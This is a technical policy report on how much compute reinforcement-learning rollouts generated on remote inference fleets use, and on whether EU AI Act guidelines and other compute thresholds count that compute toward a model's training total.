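# Counting reinforcement-learning rollout compute generated on remote inference fleets

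## How reinforcement learning divides into generating attempts and updating the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and changing the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning raised a pretrained model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

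Pretraining uses text that already exists. Reinforcement learning starts from a list of tasks, and the model generates the attempts it learns from, so one training run contains two kinds of work. Some chips, often the larger share, run the model to produce attempts. This is inference, the same operation that answers a customer's question in a chat window. Other chips use the scored attempts to update the model. The two sets of chips can be in one room, or in different countries under different owners. This makes it harder to count the computing that went into a model, and some laws now impose duties based on that total.

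In this report, the policy is the version of the model under training that is currently generating attempts. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task, including the reasoning and any calls to tools such as a code interpreter. The trainer is the chips and software that compute changes to the model, and an update is one such change. An inference fleet is a set of chips that run a model to produce output for customers or for rollouts.

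### One training step

For example, the system might send a mathematics problem with a known answer to the inference fleet, where the policy writes eight answers. The answers differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce both wrong and right answers. A grader scores all eight. For mathematics, the grader can be a short program that compares the final result with the correct one, and for programming it can run the code against tests. Writing tasks have no such check, so developers often use another language model as the grader. A real training step handles many problems at once. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of open-source training software, describes 64 prompts with eight answers each, or 512 rollouts, as typical.

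Next, the system compares each score with the others in its group. The most common open method for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives every answer an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers are right and score 1, while six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) points out that such a group produces no training signal, although the fleet has already used compute to generate it.

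The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which removes the second model but requires more generation because each problem needs several answers. Groups usually hold 8 or 16 answers, according to Chen and colleagues, but the original DeepSeekMath run used 64. Some newer work, such as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), doesn't use groups.

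The trainer then uses the rollouts and their advantages to compute a gradient. The gradient gives the direction and size of a change to each of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, that would make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The trainer applies the change, which completes one update, and sends the new weights to the inference fleet, a step called weight synchronization. The fleet then generates the next batch of answers with the slightly changed policy.

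The inference fleet sends rollouts to the trainer, which sends back updated weights. The rollouts usually include the probability that the policy gave each token when it generated it. The trainer uses these probabilities because the weights may have changed since then. It divides the current policy's probability for a token by the recorded one to measure how far the two versions have drifted apart on that token. If the policy generated a token with probability 0.20 and the current weights give it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. GRPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio but stops giving credit beyond a set limit, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The trainer described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) instead recomputes the probabilities with its own weights at the start of the optimization step.

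Rollouts are usually much smaller than the model's weights. If 512 rollouts run to 8,000 tokens each, they total about 4 million tokens, or some 33 megabytes at four bytes for each token and four for its probability. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights of a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, take up about 16 gigabytes. Every copy of the model in the fleet needs these weights. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of several terabytes for the largest models. Rollouts can also be large, however, and Hugging Face mentions tens of gigabytes per batch for reasoning over very long contexts.

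### Synchronous and asynchronous operation

In a synchronous system, the two halves take turns. The fleet finishes a whole batch, the trainer updates the model, and the fleet receives the new weights before starting the next batch. This is easy to reason about but wastes a lot of chip time. Hugging Face calculates that a single Nvidia H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 56 minutes to generate 512 rollouts of 8,000 tokens, and 3.7 hours if the rollouts are four times as long. More chips shorten the wait, but the batch still isn't finished until its longest rollout is, and any chips reserved for training sit idle until then. Some developers avoid this by running both halves in turn on the same chips, which also means the weights hardly need to move.

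Asynchronous operation runs the two halves at the same time on separate chips. The fleet puts finished rollouts into a buffer, and the trainer draws from it at its own pace and sends out new weights as they become ready. Hugging Face looked at sixteen open-source libraries and reports that they had converged on this separation. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and swaps the weights in the middle of an answer, so a single rollout can begin under one version of the policy and end under another.

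The drawback is staleness, the number of updates between the version of the policy that generated a rollout and the version the trainer is about to update. If version 40 wrote an answer and the trainer has reached version 43 by the time it uses that answer, the staleness is three. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a staleness of two to five updates as common in asynchronous systems. Separating the chips itself adds to staleness. In a *KnitTrans* (2026) comparison with the same settings and controls, average staleness was about one update higher with separate pools than with shared chips.

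Answers can also be stale when generation and training take turns, if the trainer makes several updates from one round of generation. In DeepSeek's run, the policy generated 8,192 answers at a time, and the trainer split them into 16 batches and made one update on each. By the last batch, the policy that had generated the answers was fifteen updates old.

Staleness matters because the standard algorithms assume that rollouts come from the current policy or one close to it. When the gap grows large, training can become unstable, a problem that *GAC* (2026) aims to correct. Developers often combine several methods of managing staleness. They can tag each rollout with its policy version, an identifier for the weights that produced it, and discard rollouts that are too old. They can also limit the size of the buffer, or keep old rollouts and use the ratio of probabilities to correct for their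 age. Developers have to find out by experiment how much staleness a run can tolerate. A fleet that may lag by several updates can use a much slower network connection.

The arrangement predates language models. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) separated "actors", which gathered experience, from "learners", which computed gradients. In *IMPALA* (2018), the actors sent their experience to a learner, which computed the gradients.

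### Why generation can sit far from the trainer

Attempts at different problems don't depend on each other, so a group of chips that holds a complete copy of the policy can work alone for minutes at a time, as long as it receives prompts and occasional new weights. The chips within a group need fast links because a large model has to be spread over several of them, but separate groups need to exchange very little data.

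Ye and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, list generating rollouts in a separate data center from the trainer as one of the established patterns, with new weights sent out every few minutes to every few tens of minutes. One of their reasons is that companies buy chips in batches, and the chips best suited to inference may not be where the trainer is. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason. A company that serves customers must own enough chips for the busiest hour, so some are idle for the rest of the day and can be used to generate rollouts.

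Ordinary pretraining is harder to spread across sites. In the usual method, data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own slice of the data. The sites must then combine their gradients before any of them can take the next step. A gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Epoch AI estimated that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. Data centers have much faster connections, but conventional training across them still needs a lot of bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives a simulated figure of 198 gigabits per second for eight data centers.

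Distant generation is easier in good part because new weights are sent less often than gradients, though they are just as large. The DeepSeek run with the AIME result started from DeepSeek-V3's base model and took 10,400 updates, with a new round of generation only at every sixteenth. If its inference fleet had been on another continent, the trainer would have had to send it weights about 650 times, compared with 235,000 exchanges in pretraining. Weights also travel only from the trainer to the fleet, and in an asynchronous system the fleet can keep generating with the old weights while the new ones are in transit.

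A slow connection still causes delays. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Ruan and colleagues report that sending the full weights takes 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 128 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, in a setting where generating a batch takes 45 seconds. At the lower speed, the fleet would spend most of its time waiting unless the developer accepted more staleness or found a way to send less than the full weights.

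Gradient exchange works best over fast local links, but it can be adapted to slower ones. Douillard's method lets each site work alone for longer between exchanges, which cut the required bandwidth in the same simulation from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. His team at Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Distance is becoming less of an obstacle for both kinds of work, but reinforcement learning is naturally easier to split between sites because its two halves exchange completed attempts and updated models, and do so comparatively rarely.

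### What a compute threshold is for

The computing in a training run is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of these operations that count toward a model's training total under a given rule. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply.

Lawmakers use training-compute thresholds because nobody can reliably predict how capable or dangerous a model will be before it exists. A developer can, however, estimate the operations in a training run before starting it, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The threshold is a coarse filter that selects a small number of models for closer attention, such as testing or reporting, and spares developers of small models the paperwork. The European Union's AI Act sets a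 threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets one of 10^26.

To apply a filter of this kind, someone must be able to identify the computing that made the model. For pretraining in one large data center, that is roughly the computing done at the site. Epoch AI observes that compute is easy to track while it stays in a few massive sites, or in smaller ones joined by dedicated fiber, and that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on frontier training staying that way. Reinforcement learning with a remote inference fleet fits this pattern poorly, because much of the work may happen on chips that look from outside as if they could be serving customers, and the site that updates the weights may be modest in size.

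Do the operations used to generate rollouts count toward the model's training total? If an inspector finds a busy inference fleet in one country and a small trainer in another, how could the inspector show that both are part of the same training run?

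## Arithmetic: what share of the compute goes to rollouts

Whether rollouts are counted matters in practice only if they make up a significant share of a model's total compute. Developers rarely publish how much compute goes to generating rollouts and how much to updating the model, but a standard approximation gives a rough estimate of the split from the model's size, the number of tokens it generates and the number used for updates.

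### What one token costs

A language model processes each token in a forward pass, a calculation in which each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore performs about 2N operations per token, whether it is reading the token or generating it.

Training on a token takes about 6N FLOPs. The trainer runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass has two parts, each requiring about as much compute as the forward pass. One carries the error signal back from layer to layer, and the other calculates how each weight should change. Together they add 4N FLOPs to the forward pass's 2N. The trainer updates the weights only once per batch, so this step adds very little compute per token.

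Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. Developers still use this convention. Magic, which builds coding models, uses it in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to compare its models with those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia.

Many recent models send each token through only some of their weights. N counts only these active parameters, so it is much smaller than the advertised size. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

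### The share formula

Suppose the inference fleet generates G tokens and the trainer learns from a fraction f of them. This fraction is the retention rate. Generation costs 2N × G. If the trainer uses each kept token once, the updates cost 6N × f × G. Dividing generation by the sum of the two gives

rollout share = 2 ÷ (2 + 6f)

N and G cancel, so the share doesn't depend on model size or run length. Rollouts are 25% of the reinforcement-learning operations if the trainer uses every generated token, and 50% if it uses one in three. At a retention rate of 0.25 they are 57%, and at 0.1 they are 77%.

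Developers discard some rollouts because they are too stale, because the software crashed during the task, or because every answer in the group got the same score. Developers can also deliberately generate many attempts at a hard problem and train on only a few. Patel and AJ put the number of attempts per question at anywhere from a few to hundreds.

Retention can also change during a run, because more groups consist entirely of right answers as the policy improves. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes this problem in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about its coding model. It responded by selecting and creating harder tasks as the run went on.

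Some trainers process every rollout, including those with no signal. Their retention rate is 1 for this calculation, because the chips still perform the operations. DeepSeek's trainer processed all 8,192 answers in each round, so by the formula rollouts made up about a quarter of that run's operations.

### What changes the share

Real systems do more than generate each answer once and train on it once. The table shows three common additions at a retention rate of 0.25, with compute per generated token in multiples of N.

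| Arrangement | Generation | Trainer | Grader | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 57% |
| Trainer uses each kept token twice | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Trainer recomputes the probabilities of kept tokens | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| A grader as large as the policy reads every answer | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 36% |

Reusing tokens lowers the rollout share because the trainer performs 6N FLOPs each time it trains on a token, while the fleet generates that token only once. If the trainer uses each kept token k times, the share is 2 ÷ (2 + 6fk).

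Recomputing probabilities, as the INTELLECT-2 trainer does, takes one extra forward pass over the kept tokens. Some versions of GRPO add another pass through a frozen copy of the starting model, to keep the policy from drifting too far from it. With both passes, the rollout share in the example falls to 44%. Cursor used a more selective method for Composer 2.5. Where the policy had made a particular mistake, the system inserted a short hint into the text and ran the model again. The trainer then moved the policy toward the resulting probabilities for that one turn.

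A grading program uses almost no compute, but a language model used as a grader performs a forward pass on every token it reads, and it uses more compute if it writes out its own reasoning. This grading is also inference, and it can run on the same fleet. Counting it as part of generating rollouts raises the share in the last row of the table from 36% to 73%. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that developers may also generate millions of responses to train a grader model, which takes further compute.

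Long contexts mainly affect the total compute. The 2N rule counts only the work done with the weights, and leaves out attention, the step that compares each new token with the earlier ones in the rollout. In a conventional model with 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and 10,240 numbers to represent each token, attention takes as much compute as the weights once about 61,000 tokens precede the new one. Over a rollout of 200,000 tokens, it raises the average compute per token to about 2.6 times the 2N figure. Cursor says rollouts for Composer 2.5 could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Many newer models, however, use forms of attention that need less compute.

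The trainer has the same extra work, again about three times over, so the split between rollouts and training barely changes if kept and discarded rollouts are equally long. If the developer mostly discards long ones, the rollout share rises. It also rises when a model uses tools and the fleet doesn't keep its stored calculations between calls, because the fleet must then reprocess the whole history after each call, while the trainer processes it once.

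### A worked example

In this example, a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the fleet generates 4 trillion tokens, and the trainer makes one training pass over 1 trillion of them.

| Work | Tokens | Operations per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6N | 9 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts | 4 trillion | 2N | 8 × 10^23 |
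| Updates | 1 trillion | 6N | 6 × 10^23 |

The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP with rollouts and 9.6 × 10^24 without them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two, so whether the model exceeds it depends only on whether rollouts are counted.

This example deliberately puts the model close to the threshold. Rollouts add only about 8% to the total, which would not change whether a model at half or twice the threshold crosses it. The result also depends on the retention rate. If the trainer used every token, the fleet would need to generate 1 trillion tokens, and the total would be 9.8 × 10^24, below the threshold under either rule. At a retention rate of 0.1, the fleet would generate 10 trillion tokens, and the total would reach 1.16 × 10^25.

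Four trillion tokens is equivalent to 500 million answers of 8,000 tokens each, or 20 million long agent rollouts of 200,000 tokens each. By comparison, DeepSeek's run produced about 5.3 million answers.

The example also leaves out grading, recomputed probabilities, attention and everything the developer did before the final run. That last item can be large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, over slightly later periods, are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released, and some of that work would have included rollouts.

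### From operations to chips

Thresholds count operations, but someone who visits a data center finds chips. The conversion depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and the reinforcement learning lasts 30 days. Generating the rollouts takes about 3,090 chips at 10% utilization, and the updates take about 770 at 30% utilization. Rollouts are then 57% of the reinforcement-learning operations but use 80% of the chips. If pretraining also runs at 30% utilization, rollouts are 8% of all the operations used to train the model and 20% of the chip-hours.

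Generation has lower utilization mainly because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and it can't start on an answer's next token until it has finished the current one. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion weights at two bytes each. Each weight read is used in only two operations per answer in progress, so generating a single answer would use about 0.3% of the chip's peak speed. Generating thirty answers at once would use about 10%, because they share each reading of the weights.

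Larger batches raise the rollout fleet's utilization, but only up to a point, because each answer needs its own stored record of earlier tokens (the KV cache). This record takes up memory, has to be read for each new token, and grows with the length of the answer. Training uses the hardware more efficiently because the whole answer already exists, so the trainer can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. The fleet's utilization falls further when it has to wait for the longest rollouts or for new weights.

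The example assumes the 10% and 30%, and the chip count is very sensitive to the 10%. If generation reached 20%, it would need about 1,540 chips, or 67% of those in use. At 3%, it would need about 10,300, or 93%.

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, also had to assume a utilization rate to convert operations into costs. Their main text uses 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning as a whole, while their appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. Overall utilization in the worked example, counting both halves, is 14%, which is within the main text's range for reinforcement learning but above the appendix's. At 10% overall, the same run would need about 5,400 chips for the month, and at 1% about 54,000. Because utilization is so uncertain, the number of chips in a fleet is a poor guide to how many operations it has contributed.

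The number format also matters, because chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov says the advantage is usually twofold but 4.4-fold for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If a fleet generates in 8-bit format while the trainer works in 16-bit, a plain count of FLOPs weights their operations equally, even though the fleet's take less chip time.

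### How large reinforcement learning is beside pretraining

Rollouts can make up most of the compute in reinforcement learning but little of a model's total if pretraining is much larger. If r is the ratio of reinforcement-learning operations to pretraining operations, and s is the rollout share from the formula above, rollouts make up s × r ÷ (1 + r) of the combined total. With s at 57%, that is about 3% when reinforcement learning is a twentieth the size of pretraining, 10% when it is a fifth the size, 29% when the two are equal, and 48% when reinforcement learning is five times as large.

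For the first reasoning models, r was probably small. Epoch AI writes that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. It guesses that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning as a small fraction of training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, and cautions that public data on how it scales is limited.

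DeepSeek's run is one of the few that outsiders can check. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, but DeepSeek's published schedule suggests a much lower figure. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning used about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining under the 2N and 6N rule. To reach one-fifth, the answers would have to average about 400,000 tokens, but DeepSeek capped them at 65,536.

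Compute for reasoning training grew quickly from that low base. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it was increasing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pretraining compute would overtake it within half a year. This growth can't last long, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

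Chips aren't the only limit on scaling up post-training, the work that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that this scaling takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, and gives this as one reason OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Developers have also scaled up post-training at different speeds. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. It puts the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at probably under 5% at launch and says Google increased it for Gemini 3. In its account, OpenAI went furthest, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model and getting 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. These are an analyst firm's estimates,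 and the developers haven't confirmed them.

Cursor provides the strongest evidence that post-training can use more compute than pretraining. Digital Applied reported in February 2026 that post-training Cursor's Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining its base model, after Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold. Cursor states that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, went into "additional training and RL".

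Both statements come from the developer, so they carry more weight than outside estimates, but neither gives a separate figure for reinforcement learning. Cursor also did continued pretraining on Kimi K2.5 before the reinforcement learning, and the 85% includes both stages. If the other 15% is the original base model, reinforcement learning would have used more compute than the base model even if it accounted for only a fifth of the 85%.

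Cursor also doesn't say how it measures "compute". If it counts chip-hours, low utilization makes reinforcement learning's share larger than its share of operations. In the worked example, reinforcement learning accounts for 13% of the operations and 25% of the chip-hours. Cursor is also unusual because it specializes in coding and starts with another company's model. A developer that pretrains a much larger model would have a lower ratio for the same amount of reinforcement learning.

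The resource demands of post-training seem to have kept rising through 2026. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares them with those of pretraining in early 2023, when researchers outside the largest companies were losing the ability to take part, but doesn't give a ratio.

Anthropic has disclosed a figure for total training compute but not the share used for rollouts. In December 2026 it said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov notes that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

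The reported clarification doesn't settle whether the figure includes the operations that generated rollouts. For a model with equal amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning and a retention rate of 0.25, including rollouts would raise a total of 8 × 10^25 to 1.12 × 10^26, moving it from below California's threshold to above it.

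## What laws and official guidance count

The European Union's legal texts are the most detailed of those that set compute thresholds about what belongs in a training total. The AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". A recital, an explanatory passage before the law's articles, adds that this includes compute for methods meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

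The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail, including an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it intends to follow its own reading. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

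### Two definitions of training compute

The Act's lighter duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission puts a model in this class if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure if it is in this higher-risk class.

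The annex defines training compute differently for the two tests. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the systemic-risk test, it is the cumulative amount, and providers should generally include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Rollouts fit the cumulative definition easily. The policy learns from them, so the compute that produced them contributed to its capabilities.

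The narrower definition is harder to apply to rollouts. The trainer's forward and backward passes contribute directly to an update on any reading. A rollout arguably does too, because the trainer computes the gradient from its tokens. But the annex has a separate rule that adds synthetic data generation to the cumulative total, and no such rule for the narrower definition. The Commission would have had less need for that rule if generating training data already counted as a direct contribution. This suggests that rollouts are excluded for ordinary models, but it is not conclusive.

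The phrase can also be read broadly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended almost the same words as the default definition of cumulative compute, with specific exclusions. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's research service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It also pointed out that self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, relies heavily on "inference-style computation", and that the term "cumulative compute" needed clarifying.

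The choice of definition can matter for small models. If the model in the worked example had 1 billion parameters and the same token counts, its compute would be 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP without rollouts and 1.04 × 10^23 with them. Those figures fall on either side of the 10^23 line, though the line is only indicative and a capable model just below it can still qualify.

### Whether a rollout is synthetic data

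If a model trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the Commission wants the cumulative total to include the forward passes that generated it, "including discarded data". In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and selects the top 10 for training. All 100 count because the developer needed them to get the top 10.

Reinforcement learning does something very similar. A model generates text, called a rollout, which the trainer learns from and developers usually keep private. If a developer has the policy write 100 answers, keeps the 10 with the highest scores and trains the policy to imitate them, that exactly matches the Commission's example, and many researchers would call it a simple form of reinforcement learning. GRPO also learns from the bad answers and gets new ones from the updated policy, but neither difference is a reason to count less compute.

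A developer could still object that the annex never mentions reinforcement learning or rollouts, and that "synthetic data" means a dataset prepared in advance. Even if that objection succeeded, rollouts used in training would count, since the general rule covers them and the Commission's list of exclusions doesn't name them. Discarded rollouts might not count. A rollout that the trainer never used arguably contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, so the synthetic data rule is the main reason to count it.

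In the worked example, that would decide whether the total crosses the threshold. The fleet spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP on rollouts that the trainer keeps and 6 × 10^23 on those it discards. Counting only the kept rollouts gives a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Including the discarded ones raises the total to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

The Commission's reason for counting discarded samples applies better to some rollouts than to others. A group of eight right answers gives the policy no training signal, but the developer couldn't know that before generating it, just as it couldn't know which 10 samples would be best. Rollouts that went stale because of a slow connection weren't necessary in this sense, though the Commission's wording seems to cover them too.

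It may also cover output that nobody generated for training. Suppose a developer's model answers customers' questions, and the developer later trains a new model on those answers. The forward passes that produced the answers also generated private training data, so compute used to serve customers could be added to a training total months later.

### What providers may leave out

Under the annex, providers also need not include some kinds of compute, such as compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission excludes this compute because the data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The wording doesn't require that someone else generated the data, so a developer that published its rollouts before training on them could try to claim the exclusion. The stated reason would hardly apply, though, because the developer would know where the data came from.

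Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) also don't count toward the total if they are purely diagnostic. If an inference fleet spends one hour running the policy on test problems to track its progress and the next hour running it on training problems, only the second hour counts, even though the chips do the same work in both.

A further exclusion covers research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments in generating synthetic data. A developer can therefore leave out a reinforcement-learning run that it abandoned, but not the discarded rollouts of a run that worked. The exclusion is less clear if, for example, training becomes unstable at update 3,000 and the developer restarts from the weights it saved at update 2,500. The developer has a good case for excluding the rollouts for the lost 500 updates, because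 they did not contribute to the final model. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, would also exclude discarded branches of a model.

Providers may also exclude the compute used to recalculate activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, which trainers often delete to save memory and compute again during the backward pass. An inference fleet does something comparable when it reprocesses a rollout's history after a tool call. In a rollout of 200,000 tokens with 50 evenly spaced tool calls, a fleet that stored nothing between calls would reprocess about 5 million tokens, or about 25 times the rollout's length. The exclusion could plausibly cover this work, so two developers with identical runs might report very different totals if only one of them excludes it.

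Graders are the least settled case. The Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, including reward models, which score answers, and the value models used in Proximal Policy Optimization, but it doesn't address the compute used to run them. A grader's forward passes don't generate the rollout, so the synthetic data rule doesn't clearly apply. But they contribute to capabilities by determining which behavior the trainer reinforces, so running a grader probably counts even though training it doesn't. In the worked example, a grader the same size as the policy would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it read every answer, as much as generating the rollouts.

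The annex makes a similar distinction for distillation, in which one model learns from another. It excludes the compute used to train the parent model but counts the forward passes in which the parent generates private training data for its successor.

### How the estimation formulas treat rollouts

Providers can choose their own way of estimating compute. The Commission describes two, and neither works for rollouts without some adjustment.

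For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the annex uses the earlier 6 × N × D rule but writes it as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D includes only the tokens the trainer learned from, the formula leaves out generation. If the provider adds all the generated tokens to D, the formula counts a backward pass that never took place for each one and gives three times the actual compute for generation. Adding a separate term of 2 × P × G, where G is the number of generated tokens, avoids both errors.

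The annex's more general formula doesn't match the Commission's description of it. The description multiplies the number of full passes, each a forward and a backward pass together, by the operations in a full pass, but the equation replaces the number of full passes with the number of forward passes. The two numbers are equal in pretraining because every forward pass has a backward pass. Rollouts have only forward passes, so their compute is zero under the description and three times the actual amount under the equation.

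The second method calculates operations from the hardware used, reversing the earlier conversion from operations to chips. This lets it measure generation as well as training, but the result depends heavily on the utilization figure. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, while the rollout fleet in the worked example reaches 10%. The annex also doesn't precisely define "GPU utilisation". Monitoring software often reports the share of time that a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even on a fleet running at a tenth of its peak speed.

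The table applies these methods to the worked example. Pretraining and updates stay at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP throughout.

| Method | Rollout FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD, counting only tokens used for updates | 0 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 6PD plus 2PG for generation | 8 × 10^23 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| The annex's equation, counting every forward pass | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^25 |
| Hardware method, rollout fleet at 10% | 8 × 10^23 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
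| Hardware method, rollout fleet at 50% | 4 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^25 |

6PD also undercounts compute for long rollouts because it ignores attention, which can more than double the compute per token. The Commission limits the formula to models whose parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the context length, but any modern language model meets that condition. The condition should use the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, instead of its parameter count.

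Whichever method a provider uses, it must document its assumptions, and its estimate must, in its best judgment, be accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to obtain, especially before training is finished, so a provider can't use it to leave out compute that it knows should count. The margin may still make such an omission hard to notice. In the worked example, including rollouts raises the total by only 8%. At a retention rate of 0.25, leaving out rollouts is enough to exceed the margin only if reinforcement learning takes more than about two-thirds as many operations as pretraining.

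The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before pretraining, when they may not know how much reinforcement learning will follow, and then to track the total throughout the model's life. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. In its guidelines, the Commission doesn't ask for separate figures for rollouts and updates, or for a list of the data centers involved.

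### When a company trains another company's model

Many developers apply reinforcement learning to a model that someone else pretrained. The Commission regards such a developer as the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

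This test does not define compute itself but refers to the definition in the annex, although the cross-reference is three paragraphs off and leads to a passage on enforcement. The narrower definition therefore seems to apply to an ordinary general-purpose model, and the cumulative definition, under which rollouts would count, to a model with systemic risk.

Suppose a company starts with a 100-billion-parameter model that another developer pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third limit is 10^24 FLOP. The company then runs the reinforcement learning from the worked example, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP for updates and 8 × 10^23 for rollouts. The updates alone are well under the limit, but counting rollouts brings the total to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and makes the company a provider, with documentation and copyright duties for the changes it made.

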